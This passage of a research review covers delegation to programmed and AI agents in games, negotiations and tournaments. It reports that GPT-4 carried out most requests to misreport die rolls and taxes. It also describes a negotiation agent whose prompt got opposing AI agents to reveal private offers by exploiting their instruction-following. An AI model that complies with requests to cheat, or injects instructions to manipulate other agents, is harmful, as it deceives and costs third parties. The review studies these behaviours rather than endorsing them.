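Kolumbus and Nisan's theorems could apply to language-model agents if the agents minimise regret and treat the user's report as their goal. The evidence for both is mixed. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that language models often achieved low regret in simple prediction tasks and in repeated games, where their play tended towards equilibrium. But this didn't hold for every task, and the models tested are now old. Low regret alone wouldn't guarantee the first-price result either, because that result also requires agents to avoid actions that have done badly so far.

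It is even less clear that a model given a false goal will act on it as stated. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that models kept their own tendencies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whatever personality the prompt gave them. Claude stayed fairly cooperative even when told to be selfish, and models' strategies changed with the language of the prompt. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) found that, in games with four agents, the effect of showing a model the payoffs depended on the model and on whether it had also been given a persona. A user who understates her cost by a fifth therefore cannot count on her agent to behave like the agent of a firm whose costs really are a fifth lower.

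Many negotiations also happen only once. Two agents that haggle over a car for ten minutes don't have thousands of rounds in which to adapt to each other. A seller may still gain by telling her agent that she won't take less than $9,000 when she would accept $8,000. Her agent may then hold out for more, or lose a sale that she wanted. To choose the right lie, she has to predict how both her agent and the buyer's will react to it, which users often can't do.

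None of these experiments tests the full users' game, in which people choose what to tell language-model agents that then learn from each other over many rounds. Dube's models come closest, but they faced a fixed distribution of rival bids and learned nothing between auctions. For now, the case for lying to a language-model agent rests on an analogy with simpler programs. The analogy is strongest when a user enters a number and the agent bids thousands of times, and weakest when she describes her goals in a paragraph and the agent negotiates once.

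## Laboratory experiments in which people program an agent to play for them

The theory so far assumes that a principal wants the same outcome whether she acts herself or instructs an agent. For example, if Ana would send Ben the real file herself, she would also tell her agent to send it. Experimenters can test this by having some people play a game directly and others play it through a program, with the same payoffs for both.

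Research on human intermediaries suggested that delegation would make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people could choose somebody else to decide how much of their money to give away. They tended to choose whoever gave the least, and donations fell. In another experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher, people could use a delegate to shift punishment away from themselves.

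### Deciding before the game starts

In 2018, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch reported that people who bargained through an agent they had programmed treated the other side more fairly than people who bargained directly. Fernández Domingos and colleagues reported the same effect when participants stated in advance what they would do in every possible situation, without being told that they were programming anything, so the extra fairness didn't depend on a machine.

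The three researchers then studied self-driving cars in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019). They used a social dilemma, a game in which each person's interest conflicts with the group's, as in the dataset swap. People cooperated more when they programmed their cars than when they drove themselves. The experiments had 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

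De Melo and colleagues found that programming made short-term selfish rewards less salient, which encouraged cooperation. Participants' past experience also affected how they programmed the cars, and the effect appeared in a setting without cars too. In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch said the results surprised the team, who had expected AI representatives to make people more selfish.

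### A target that the group can miss

Fernández Domingos and colleagues used the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything.

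If everyone pays 2 per round, the group reaches the target and each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps only 4 on average. But if one player pays nothing and the other five make up the difference, that player keeps all 40.

Some participants played directly. Others picked one of five ready-made agents, labelled only with letters. Three paid a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4). Another paid only if the rest of the group had paid 10 or less in the previous round, and the last paid only if the rest had paid 10 or more. A third set of participants configured their own agent by choosing its first payment, a threshold for the others' total, and what to pay when that total was above, at or below the threshold. Nobody could change an agent once the game had started.

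Eight of the 12 groups that played directly reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 that picked an agent and 7 of the 8 that configured one. These samples are small. If delegation made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in six.

Of the agents that participants configured, 31% always paid 2, about 41% paid more when the others paid less, and 8% never paid anything. Payoffs varied more among players who used agents than among those who played directly. Most participants said they would rather play the game themselves next time, although this preference was weaker among those who had configured their agent.

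When three people played alongside three agents copied from successful groups, 11 of 16 groups reached the target, about the same as without agents. In the groups that failed, 80% of the people thought humans had contributed more than the agents, but the agents had contributed very slightly more.

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger follow-up with 460 people in 115 groups of four. Each group had a target of 80 units and only a 50% risk of losing everything if it fell short. Players average 20 units each whether everyone contributes a fair share or nobody contributes, so the group has no financial reason to prefer either.

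Delegators paid something in more rounds than direct players. When the options were 0, 2 and 4, groups of delegators also paid more in total but were no more likely to reach the target. When players could pay any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the direct groups reached the target, significantly more than the groups of delegators. The delegators' totals varied more, so some groups overshot the target and others fell short. A direct player who sees in round nine that the group is 6 units short can pay extra, while a delegator has to program that correction in advance.

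### Why a program might be kinder than its author

Researchers have offered several explanations for these results, and most of the experiments don't separate them.

**Deciding in advance.** The best evidence for this explanation is the 2018 bargaining study, in which people became fairer when they committed to their moves beforehand, even without an agent. The study does not show why deciding early matters.

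People who write a program may think in general rules because they have to consider many situations at once, so the gain from one selfish move may seem less important. De Melo and colleagues' finding about short-term rewards fits this explanation. They also suggested in 2018 that people rely on social norms when they write a program. An experimenter could separate the effect of thinking in rules from the effect of deciding early by asking some people to choose one particular move in advance and others to write a rule for the whole game.

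Programming an agent may distance people from their emotions. Direct players may fear being exploited, or retaliate when they are. In Fernández Domingos and colleagues' direct games, most people paid 2 at first, but did so less often as the game went on. An agent retaliates only if its owner planned for it, and just 10% of the configured agents were the type that paid more when others paid more. The researchers caution that the far more common compensating agents can also be selfish, because they let others pay first.

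People who delegate to an agent can't abandon their plan partway through the game. Schelling's bargainers used commitments to change what the other side did, but here nobody saw the others' agents before choosing their own, so delegation mainly protected people from their own later temptations.

Terrucha and colleagues tested how well such commitments last by surprising players with a second game and letting delegators reprogram their agents before it. With three payment options, the delegators' average total fell from about 92 to 80, which was exactly the target. Groups playing directly that had lost the first game because some members paid nothing tended to give up in the second. The delegators therefore didn't abandon the common target when they had the chance, but they still couldn't change their agents' play during a game. Letting people take over from their agents halfway through a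 game would be a better test.

### Cheating by rule, by example and by goal

In all these games, other players gain when an agent behaves well. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied a task with no other players. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

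In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports through one of three interfaces. A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. The results for those who did so were very similar:

| Who reports, and how | What the participant does | Honest participants | 95% interval, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
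| Participant | Reports each roll | 95% | 90–98% |
| Program, by explicit rules | States what to report for each possible roll | About 75% | 67–81% |
| Program, by training data | Picks an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% | 43–60% |
| Program, by a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | 8–19% |

A participant who programs with explicit rules has to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6" to cheat. With the dial, she can get the program to lie just by asking for profit. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them cheat with less damage to their self-image.

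If two instructions that lead to the same false report can be worth different amounts to the person who gives them, the payoffs of the principal-level game can't depend only on the outcome of the base game.

The dial exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would be honest about 14% of the time, close to the observed 15%. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, whereas random choice would put that share at one in six. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

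The fall from 95% to 75% with explicit rules surprised the researchers and is a problem for the optimistic explanations above. These participants decided in advance, wrote general rules and couldn't back out, yet they cheated more than people who reported each roll as they saw it. Those features of delegation evidently don't make people behave better in every setting.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. Participants classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Independent raters put the share at 40%. Requests to cheat were not significantly more common in instructions to the model than in instructions to the human. Free text allows vague requests, but it doesn't offer a ready-made "maximize profit" setting.

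The agents' behavior varied much more than the instructions they received. According to the Max Planck Institute, human agents carried out 42% of requests for full cheating, although they earned more by complying, while OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a fourth study, participants reported income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with 26% of requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61%. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current models. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions.

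Some principals choose an agent by its record instead of instructing it. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how agents had reported past die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

The programs described so far carry out a plan that a person chose. A modern AI model can also come up with the plan. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use this help in a negotiation.

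Three players hold chips of different colours. Each knows what every colour is worth to them, but not to the others. In each of nine turns, one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, one of them, chosen at random, makes the trade.

The 243 participants played three games each, with a different form of help from the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested a move, which the participant could edit. A coach commented on a move that the participant had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the participant couldn't veto it. Participants could also ignore the help on any turn. Zhu and colleagues compared the results with those of 216 people who had played without AI in an earlier experiment:

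| Help available | Share of the largest possible group gain | Participants who would choose it next time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 21% |
| Adviser | 54.3% | 44% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19% |

The delegate's advantage over no AI has a p-value of 0.033, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. Correcting for the testing of three kinds of help raises this to 10%, so the result is only suggestive.

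People tend to propose cautious trades, often one chip for one. The delegate proposed larger and less even swaps that left both sides better off. The adviser could suggest the same swaps, but participants edited 29% of its offers before sending them, and about half of those edits made the trade smaller. Only 30.5% of the coach's users changed their offer after its feedback. Many who preferred the adviser said they liked to stay in control. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the adviser, because the model took more than ten seconds to respond and each turn lasted only 60 seconds, so some people may have ignored it to save time.

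The gains seem to come from the model's skill at finding good trades. They can't come from deciding in advance or being unable to back out, because participants decided each turn whether to delegate, after seeing how the game was going.

Delegation may also affect people who don't use it. Suppose Ana and Ben delegate but a third player, Carla, declines. She can still accept the better offers that their delegates make, but Ana and Ben receive offers that Carla writes herself, which are likely to be more cautious. Her refusal may therefore leave all three worse off than if she had delegated.

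The data fit the first half of this explanation. In games with the delegate, people who never used it for an offer gained an average of 21.8% of the group maximum each, compared with 20.1% for those who did and 17.9% for people in the earlier experiment. But the difference from the earlier experiment isn't statistically significant after correction. Zhu and colleagues also point out that better bargainers may have been more likely to play for themselves. Games with the adviser had a similar number of valuable AI-proposed trades, yet non-users in those games gained only 16.2%.

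Zhu and colleagues call this a social dilemma of adoption, but their estimates tentatively suggest that delegating also benefits the person who does it. If so, this isn't a dilemma like the dataset swap. It's also unclear whether more delegation would have helped. In simulations where AI agents made every move, groups reached 59.5% of the maximum, slightly less than the 62.1% reached by groups whose members used the delegate for only about half of their offers. Participants also didn't know when an offer came from an AI, and they might have been more suspicious of the same offers if they had.

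### Which way delegation pushes people

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest as an open question. The answer seems to depend on the interface, the game and who bears the loss.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the interface, because Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to interfaces and kept the task the same. An interface that lets people ask for a result without saying how to get it leads to more cheating than one that makes them specify the method.

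The choice of game matters because planning ahead helps most when everybody gains from reaching a common target. In the die-roll task, the only thing to plan was how much to lie. Bargaining falls between these two cases, and the evidence on it conflicts. The 2018 study found that programmed agents were fairer, but Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite three older studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that behaved more like the selfish players of game theory.

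It probably also matters whether people know whom they are harming. In the die-roll task, cheating harms only the experimenters. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that participants cared much more about a machine partner's payoff when they knew that a human would receive it. But people may still cheat when they know who will lose. In the tax study, participants knew that cheating would cost the Red Cross money, and they still asked AI agents to declare slightly less of their income than they asked human agents to (83% against 85%).

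A customer who tells an AI model to "get me the best price" is in a situation closer to the die-roll task than to the collective-risk dilemma. She states a goal without a method, and she may see only another agent rather than the seller who bears the cost. Her agent could easily negotiate less honestly than she would. If she had to write out each false claim the agent was allowed to make, she would probably authorise fewer.

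## Tournaments, from Axelrod's programs to written prompts

In the laboratory experiments, each person's agent met only a few others. In a tournament, people submit agents that usually play every other entry, and an organiser ranks the agents by their results. The entrants are the principals, and submitting an agent is their move in the principal-level game. Their payoffs depend on who wins the prizes, so they may have reason to submit agents that would make no sense in a single match.

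### Axelrod's two rounds

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known tournaments and described them in two articles, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (both 1980). He invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the dataset swap. Fourteen people entered. Each program played 200 moves against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won.

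Two programs that cooperated throughout a match got 600 points each. The winner, tit for tat, averaged about 504. It was the shortest program in the tournament, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport.

Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. Against a program that always defects, it loses the first move, then gets 1 point per move, and loses 199 to 204. It won the tournament because it scored close to 600 against programs that were willing to cooperate, while many of its competitors provoked long runs of mutual defection. The top eight programs were all what Axelrod called "nice", meaning they never defected first.

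Axelrod published his analysis and invited entries for a second round, which attracted 62 programs from six countries. He also gave each move a small chance of being the last, so that nobody could plan to defect on move 200. The bigger change was that entrants had read about the first round. Some concluded that they should be nice and forgiving. Others expected forgiving opponents and tried to exploit them. One such program, Tester, defected on its first move. If the opponent retaliated, Tester switched to tit for tat, and if not, it kept defecting at regular intervals.

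Programs like Tester did well against lenient opponents. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first round. Axelrod had sent it to potential entrants as a sample program, but nobody submitted it. Somebody submitted it to the second round, where it came 24th. Rapoport won again with tit for tat.

A program's rank therefore depends on who else enters. If every other entry cooperated unconditionally, a program that always defected would average about 1,000 points per match of 200 moves, and tit for tat would get only 600. Axelrod accepted that no program is best against every field. He recalculated the second round's results under six hypothetical fields that gave more weight to different kinds of entries, and tit for tat won five of them and came second in the other. Its victory therefore didn't depend on one particular mix of entries, but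 all six fields consisted of programs written for the same contest.

### Sixty programs from one team

In 2004, researchers reran the tournament for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book *The Evolution of Cooperation*. This time people could submit more than one program, and a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 of the 223 entries.

The programs couldn't read each other's code, so the team gave them a fixed sequence of opening moves to use as a password. When a helper recognised one of the team's favourites, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the favourite defected and collected 5 points per move. Helpers defected against outsiders to keep the outsiders' scores down. The team took the top three places, and many of its helpers finished near the bottom.

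Suppose a favourite has 59 helpers and gets 3 points per move against each of the other 163 entries. It would average about 3.5 points per move, more than any program would get if everyone cooperated.

The team cared about its best program's rank, so a helper's low score did not hurt the team. The helper's play would look irrational if we treated the helper as the player, because it accepts 0 points per move when it could get 1 by defecting. The strategy exists only at the level of the principals, and only a principal who can field several agents can use it. A seller with dozens of accounts on an online marketplace might be able to do something similar.

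### Programs that trade and haggle

Later competitions moved from the Prisoner's Dilemma to markets. In one game of the Trading Agent Competition, which began in 2000, entrants wrote programs that bought components, assembled computers and bid for customers' orders. In 2003, entrants realised that components were cheapest on the first simulated day, so they had their agents buy enormous quantities that day. The organisers changed the rules to discourage this, but agents in the next competition still bought heavily on the first day. People who set rules for agents therefore have to predict how the designers will change their agents in response.

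The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, or ANAC, has run every year since 2010. Two programs typically negotiate over a fixed set of issues, and each has a private score for every possible deal. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) recounts de Jonge's finding that a very simple strategy called MiCRO outperformed the strongest entries from four editions. MiCRO ranks the possible deals from best to worst for its own side and moves down the list only when the opponent makes a new offer. It doesn't learn or estimate what the opponent wants. It succeeded by exploiting regularities in the test scenarios, so the competition had been a poor test of the more elaborate methods entrants were writing.

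In *Human-Agent Negotiation*, one of ANAC's current leagues, entrants submit a program that uses formal offers and free text to persuade a person who argues back. In 2026, ANAC let entrants try the interface that the human participants would use and follow their agents' scores over time. These entrants could learn much more about their agents than Axelrod's entrants could before the first round.

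### A competition of written prompts

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked entrants to write instructions in ordinary language instead of code. The competition took place online in February 2025 (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). The organisers recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries through LinkedIn and negotiation courses. About 31% reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience, and 19% had no background in computer science.

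In a preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. Each pair met twice, once in each role, which makes 64,262 negotiations. After getting feedback, 197 people submitted a prompt for the prize round, where each pair met twice in each of three scenarios, for a total of 115,836 negotiations. Press reports, such as one by the French technology site Clubic, count both rounds and give a total of more than 180,000. Parts of the paper give a figure of about 120,000, which covers only the prize round.

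All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers told it to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the advice that followed. They then described its role and the scenario, and added the entrant's prompt. A prompt could specify a personality, an opening demand, a pattern of concessions, a rule for walking away, or how to reason before each message. Each prompt had to work in any role, so the same text might guide a landlord in one negotiation and a tenant in the next.

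In the simplest prize scenario, two agents haggled over a used chair. The seller could return it to a store for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one there for $120, so both gained from any price in between. The other scenarios, a rental contract and an employment contract, each covered several issues. Some mattered more to one side and some to the other, so both could gain by trading concessions.

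The organisers scored agents on four criteria:

- Value claimed was what an agent got for itself. For the chair, this was the difference between the agreed price and what the store offered. For the contracts, it was a number of points, up to 3,500.
- Value created was the total number of points that the two sides got from a contract.
- Subjective value was the impression left on the other side, based on an AI model's answers to a standard questionnaire about the negotiation.
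- Efficiency was the number of messages, with fewer being better.

If the agents failed to agree, each got nothing in the chair scenario and 500 points in the contract scenarios. Because the scoring rewarded making a good impression, entrants had a reason to be pleasant that someone selling one chair to a stranger might not have.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) names NegoMate the overall winner. NegoMate's author told it to analyse its role, priorities and walk-away point before negotiating. It came first in points earned, second in the impression it left and third in value created.

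Some entries succeeded by exploiting weaknesses peculiar to language models. Models tend to follow instructions even from an opponent, and the agent that came second in value claimed used this to get other agents to reveal offers they should have kept private. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

### What warmth and dominance were worth

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and understanding, and dominance meant being firm and pushing for one's own interests. A prompt could score highly on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and these ratings agreed well with the model's.

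The table shows the researchers' regression estimates of how much more or less an agent claimed when its prompt scored 50 points higher on one trait and the same on the other. "No clear effect" means the estimate was not statistically significant.

| | Chair | Employment contract | Rental contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warmth, all negotiations** | +$3 | +112 points | +226 points |
| **Warmth, only when they agreed** | No clear effect | −33 points | −90 points |
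| **Dominance, all negotiations** | +$3 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| **Dominance, only when they agreed** | +$4 | +28 points | No clear effect |

Agents claimed an average of about $28 for the chair, 1,634 points for the employment contract and 1,900 for the rental contract. Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though their terms were the same as other agents' or slightly worse.

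Warm agents also created more value, almost entirely because they reached more deals. An employment contract was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together, and failing to agree was worth 1,000. Agents reached a deal 69% of the time. If every deal had been worth 4,290, the average would have been 3,270, and the actual average was 3,267. The agents varied a lot in whether they agreed, but very little in how well they traded concessions once they did. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no significant effect on value created in either contract, and its effect on the other side's impression nearly disappeared.

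Vaccaro and colleagues say that dominant agents got better terms but caused more deadlocks. The claim about terms holds for the chair and the employment contract. The claim about deadlocks is less certain, because their regressions find no significant effect of dominance on the chance of a deal in any of the four scenarios. Dominance did make conversations longer, and longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal. MIT Sloan reports that opponents routinely walked away from one agent, "The Art of the Deal", whose author had told it to be ruthless. But that prompt scored 0 for warmth as well as 100 for dominance, so it's unclear which trait caused its failures.

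The regressions also don't prove that adding warmth to a prompt improves it. Entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. One entry that asked the model to be the worst negotiator possible scored 0 for warmth, so its results made coldness look worse. A better test would add friendly language to some copies of a prompt, change nothing else, and compare the results.

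The results resemble Axelrod's finding that nice strategies succeed, but too loosely to be the strong support that the researchers see in them. Axelrod's nice programs never defected first, whereas a warm agent can flatter its opponent while demanding an extreme price. "Therapist 2.0", which scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, had instructions to do roughly that. Tit for tat also relied on being able to punish an opponent later in the same match, while an agent haggling over a chair can do little except refuse to buy or sell. Jared Curhan, a negotiation scholar and one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will put up with bad treatment.

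The 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant, on average, after seeing their first-round results. Yet warm agents had reached more deals and claimed more value in that round, and dominance had made no clear difference to value claimed. The entrants may have expected tougher opponents in the second round and made their agents tougher in response, much as some of Axelrod's entrants tried to exploit the forgiving opponents they expected. The change wasn't a complete mistake, because dominance did help in the chair scenario.

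All these figures are averages against the prompts people submitted. They don't show what would happen if everyone switched to warm prompts, and a dominant agent might then do very well. To find out, someone would have to treat the results between types of agents as a payoff table and compute its equilibria.

### Competing for the same partner

In most tournaments, the other entries are only opponents. In a real market, a seller's agent also competes with other sellers' agents for the same buyers. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues included this competition in a simulated freight market, where shippers need carriers to transport their goods.

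They wrote nine negotiating programs, each with a version for shippers and a version for carriers. Some follow written rules, some search for or calculate the best offer, and others learned from examples or by trial and error. Every shipper negotiates a price with every carrier at once, and each side has six turns. A matching procedure then decides which agreed deals go ahead. Shippers prefer the cheapest carrier and carriers prefer the highest-paying shipper, so an agent can agree on a good price and still lose the job to a competitor.

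One program had learned by trial and error in isolated negotiations. When carriers were scarce, it earned more than any of the eight other carrier programs. When shippers were scarce, the share of negotiations in which it got a job fell from 62% to 16%. With seven shippers for nine carriers, the average carrier could still get a job 78% of the time, so scarcity alone doesn't explain the drop. The program had never had to compete for a partner during training, so nothing there would have taught it that a slightly lower price might win the job.

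A second version trained against rival agents and got a job more than 91% of the time in every condition. But as a shipper, it earned less than each of its eight competitors in two of the three conditions. The researchers traced this to an engineering mistake that gave the program different inputs in the tournament than in training.

The researchers also tested nine language models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models did significantly worse than the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and never did significantly better. One model matched only 2.5% of the time because it kept exceeding the 90-second time limit on the researchers' single graphics processor. These results are weak evidence of how the largest commercial models would do.

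One team wrote all nine programs, so this tournament had no rival principals. It compares designs, but can't show which ones competing companies would choose or how they would adapt to each other's choices. It does show that a principal can watch her agent win many practice negotiations and still misjudge how it will do in the market.

### What an entrant controls

An entrant who writes a short program decides what it will do in every situation. Rapoport could have worked out tit for tat's moves against any opponent by hand. The drawback is that the entrant has to plan for everything in advance, including tricks that nobody has tried yet.

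A prompt can leave most of this to the model, which can handle an odd offer or a change of role without specific instructions. But the entrant then controls the agent's behaviour much less precisely. In one of the negotiations that Vaccaro and colleagues reproduce, an agent called "The Art of the Deal" was selling the chair. Its author had told it to bluff and never show weakness, but when it refused offers of $125 and $120, it told the buyer each time that it could sell the chair to the store for $40. It ended up without a deal. In another, "Therapist 2.0" sold its chair and a cushion for $126 to a buyer that could have bought a similar chair at the store for $120, a result that probably wouldn't please the buyer's author.

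The organisers tried to give the entrants' instructions as much influence as possible. They told the model to forget what it had learned about negotiation, and they used a setting that made its responses less random. In pilot tests, both measures made agents follow their prompts more closely. An ordinary user who asks a commercial assistant to haggle for her has even less control, because she also gets whatever negotiating habits the model learned in training.

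Because every entrant used the same model, all 197 agents also shared its weaknesses. A trick that fooled one could fool many, whereas a flaw in one of Axelrod's programs might not appear in any other. The winning prompts may not transfer to newer models. *PieArena* (2026) reports that frontier models now negotiate at the level of MBA students. It also gives models extra software that tracks what the other side seems to want and plans each round. If a model already prepares this carefully, NegoMate's long checklist would probably help it much less than it helped GPT-4o-mini. Entrants in the prompt competition could not switch to a stronger model, but most people who use AI agents can.

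## Choosing which AI model will bargain

Most people who want an AI agent to negotiate for them pick a model that somebody else has built instead of writing a program. A model's results depend on which models it has faced, so a principal has to consider which model the other side will pick, not just which model has won the most negotiations.

### Turning match results into a game

Analysts can study this choice with empirical game-theoretic analysis. They list the agents that each principal could use and run many matches between every pair, or predict the results for pairs that haven't met. They then put the average payoffs in a table and compute the Nash equilibria of the choice between agents. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) reports that researchers developed the method more than twenty years ago for situations too complex to describe with equations.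 They have since applied it to auctions, markets, recreational games and cyber-security.

Here is an invented example. Ana sells chairs to Ben, and each must use one of two models. Amber concedes readily, and Flint hardly ever does. The table shows each principal's average gain per negotiation in dollars, with Ana's first:

| | Ben uses Amber | Ben uses Flint |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana uses Amber** | 35, 35 | 20, 50 |
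| **Ana uses Flint** | 50, 20 | 10, 10 |

Two Flints do badly because they often fail to agree. In a tournament with equal numbers of each model, Flint would average $30 and Amber $27.50, so Flint would rank first. But if Ana and Ben both choose Flint for that reason, they get $10 each.

In two of the three equilibria, one principal uses Amber and the other uses Flint. In the third, each picks at random, choosing Amber 40% of the time. Against such an opponent, both models average $26, so neither principal gains by switching. Ana can't tell from this method which of the three to expect.

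An error in a single cell can change the answer. If two Flints averaged $21 each instead of $10, Flint would be the best reply to both models, and the only equilibrium would be for both principals to use it.

### A new model that nobody uses

A new model adds a row and a column to the table. In the dataset swap, making a selfish model available hurt both principals because both then chose it. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found that a new model can also help one principal and hurt the other even when neither uses it. The paper was first released in January 2026 as *The Poisoned Apple Effect* and was revised in August.

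Their payoffs come from GLEE, a benchmark introduced in 2024 to study how language models behave in economic games. The data cover 80,100 simulated games between 13 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all of which newer models have since overtaken. There are three kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if they never agree.
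- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and each has a private value for the item.
- In persuasion, a seller sends messages about a product's quality, and a buyer decides whether to believe them.

The rules also vary, for example in whether the agents have the same information and whether they can send written messages with their offers. There are eight sets of rules for bargaining, twelve for negotiation and eight for persuasion.

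In Shapira and colleagues' setup, a regulator chooses the rules and two principals choose their AI models. The regulator predicts which models the principals would choose in equilibrium under each set of rules, then picks the rules that give the fairest or most efficient result. In bargaining, fairness is 1 − 4(*p* − 0.5)², where *p* is one side's share. An equal split scores 1 and a 60–40 split scores 0.96. Failing to agree also scores 1, since both sides get nothing, so a regulator who cares only about fairness would rate it as highly as an equal split.

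In the paper's bargaining example, the principals, whom we'll call Ana and Ben, start with four models to choose from. Ana then makes a fifth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, available to both.

| | Ana's model | Ben's model | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the release** | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| **After it, old rules** | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
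| **After it, new rules** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

If the regulator kept the old rules, Ana would switch to Gemini 1.5 Pro and the result would be less fair. The regulator foresees this and adopts rules that give both agents full information. Under those rules neither principal wants Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Ana ends up with 0.03 more than at the start and Ben with 0.04 less.

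Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect and describe it as manipulation of the regulator. But Ben loses because Ana could use Gemini 1.5 Pro, not because the regulator changed the rules. Once that model is available, both principals do better under the new rules than they would under the old ones.

### How often it happens

The researchers compared more than 50,000 releases. In many of them, one principal gained and the other lost. The table shows how often these opposing shifts were Poisoned Apples, meaning that the regulator changed the rules and neither principal used the new model:

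| Game and regulator's goal | Regulator can only change the rules | Regulator can also ban one model |
|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining, fairness** | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| **Negotiation, fairness** | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| **Persuasion, efficiency** | 18.3% | 35.7% |

Across all games and goals, the share without bans reached about 30%. The old rules were no longer the best after 43% to 53% of releases.

The number of comparisons makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The figure of more than 50,000 probably comes from the 53,235 ways to add one of 13 models to a group of the others. These comparisons all reuse results from the same 13 models, so a different 13 might give quite different rates. The rates also reflect the direction of each shift but not its size.

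The effect becomes more common when the regulator can ban one model. With four models and eight sets of rules, the regulator then has 40 options instead of 8. Releasing a new model can change both the best rules and the best model to ban, which may not be the new one. The effect becomes rarer again once the regulator can ban many models.

Bans still help the regulator by its own standard of fairness, though they don't protect each principal's share. By banning the new model, the regulator can always get a result at least as fair as the best one that was available without a ban before the release.

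### Estimated payoffs and an automatic regulator

These results depend on the payoff tables, which Shapira and colleagues predicted with a linear regression in the January version. The printed formula adds a number for the rules to a number for the pair of models, so it can't produce the Poisoned Apple effect. Under this formula, new rules change every payoff by the same amount and never change which model is the best reply, so the principals would use the same models under all rules. A fairness formula of the same kind would make one set of rules the fairest whatever models were available. The reported results don't fit this, so the actual calculations must have differed from the printed formula.

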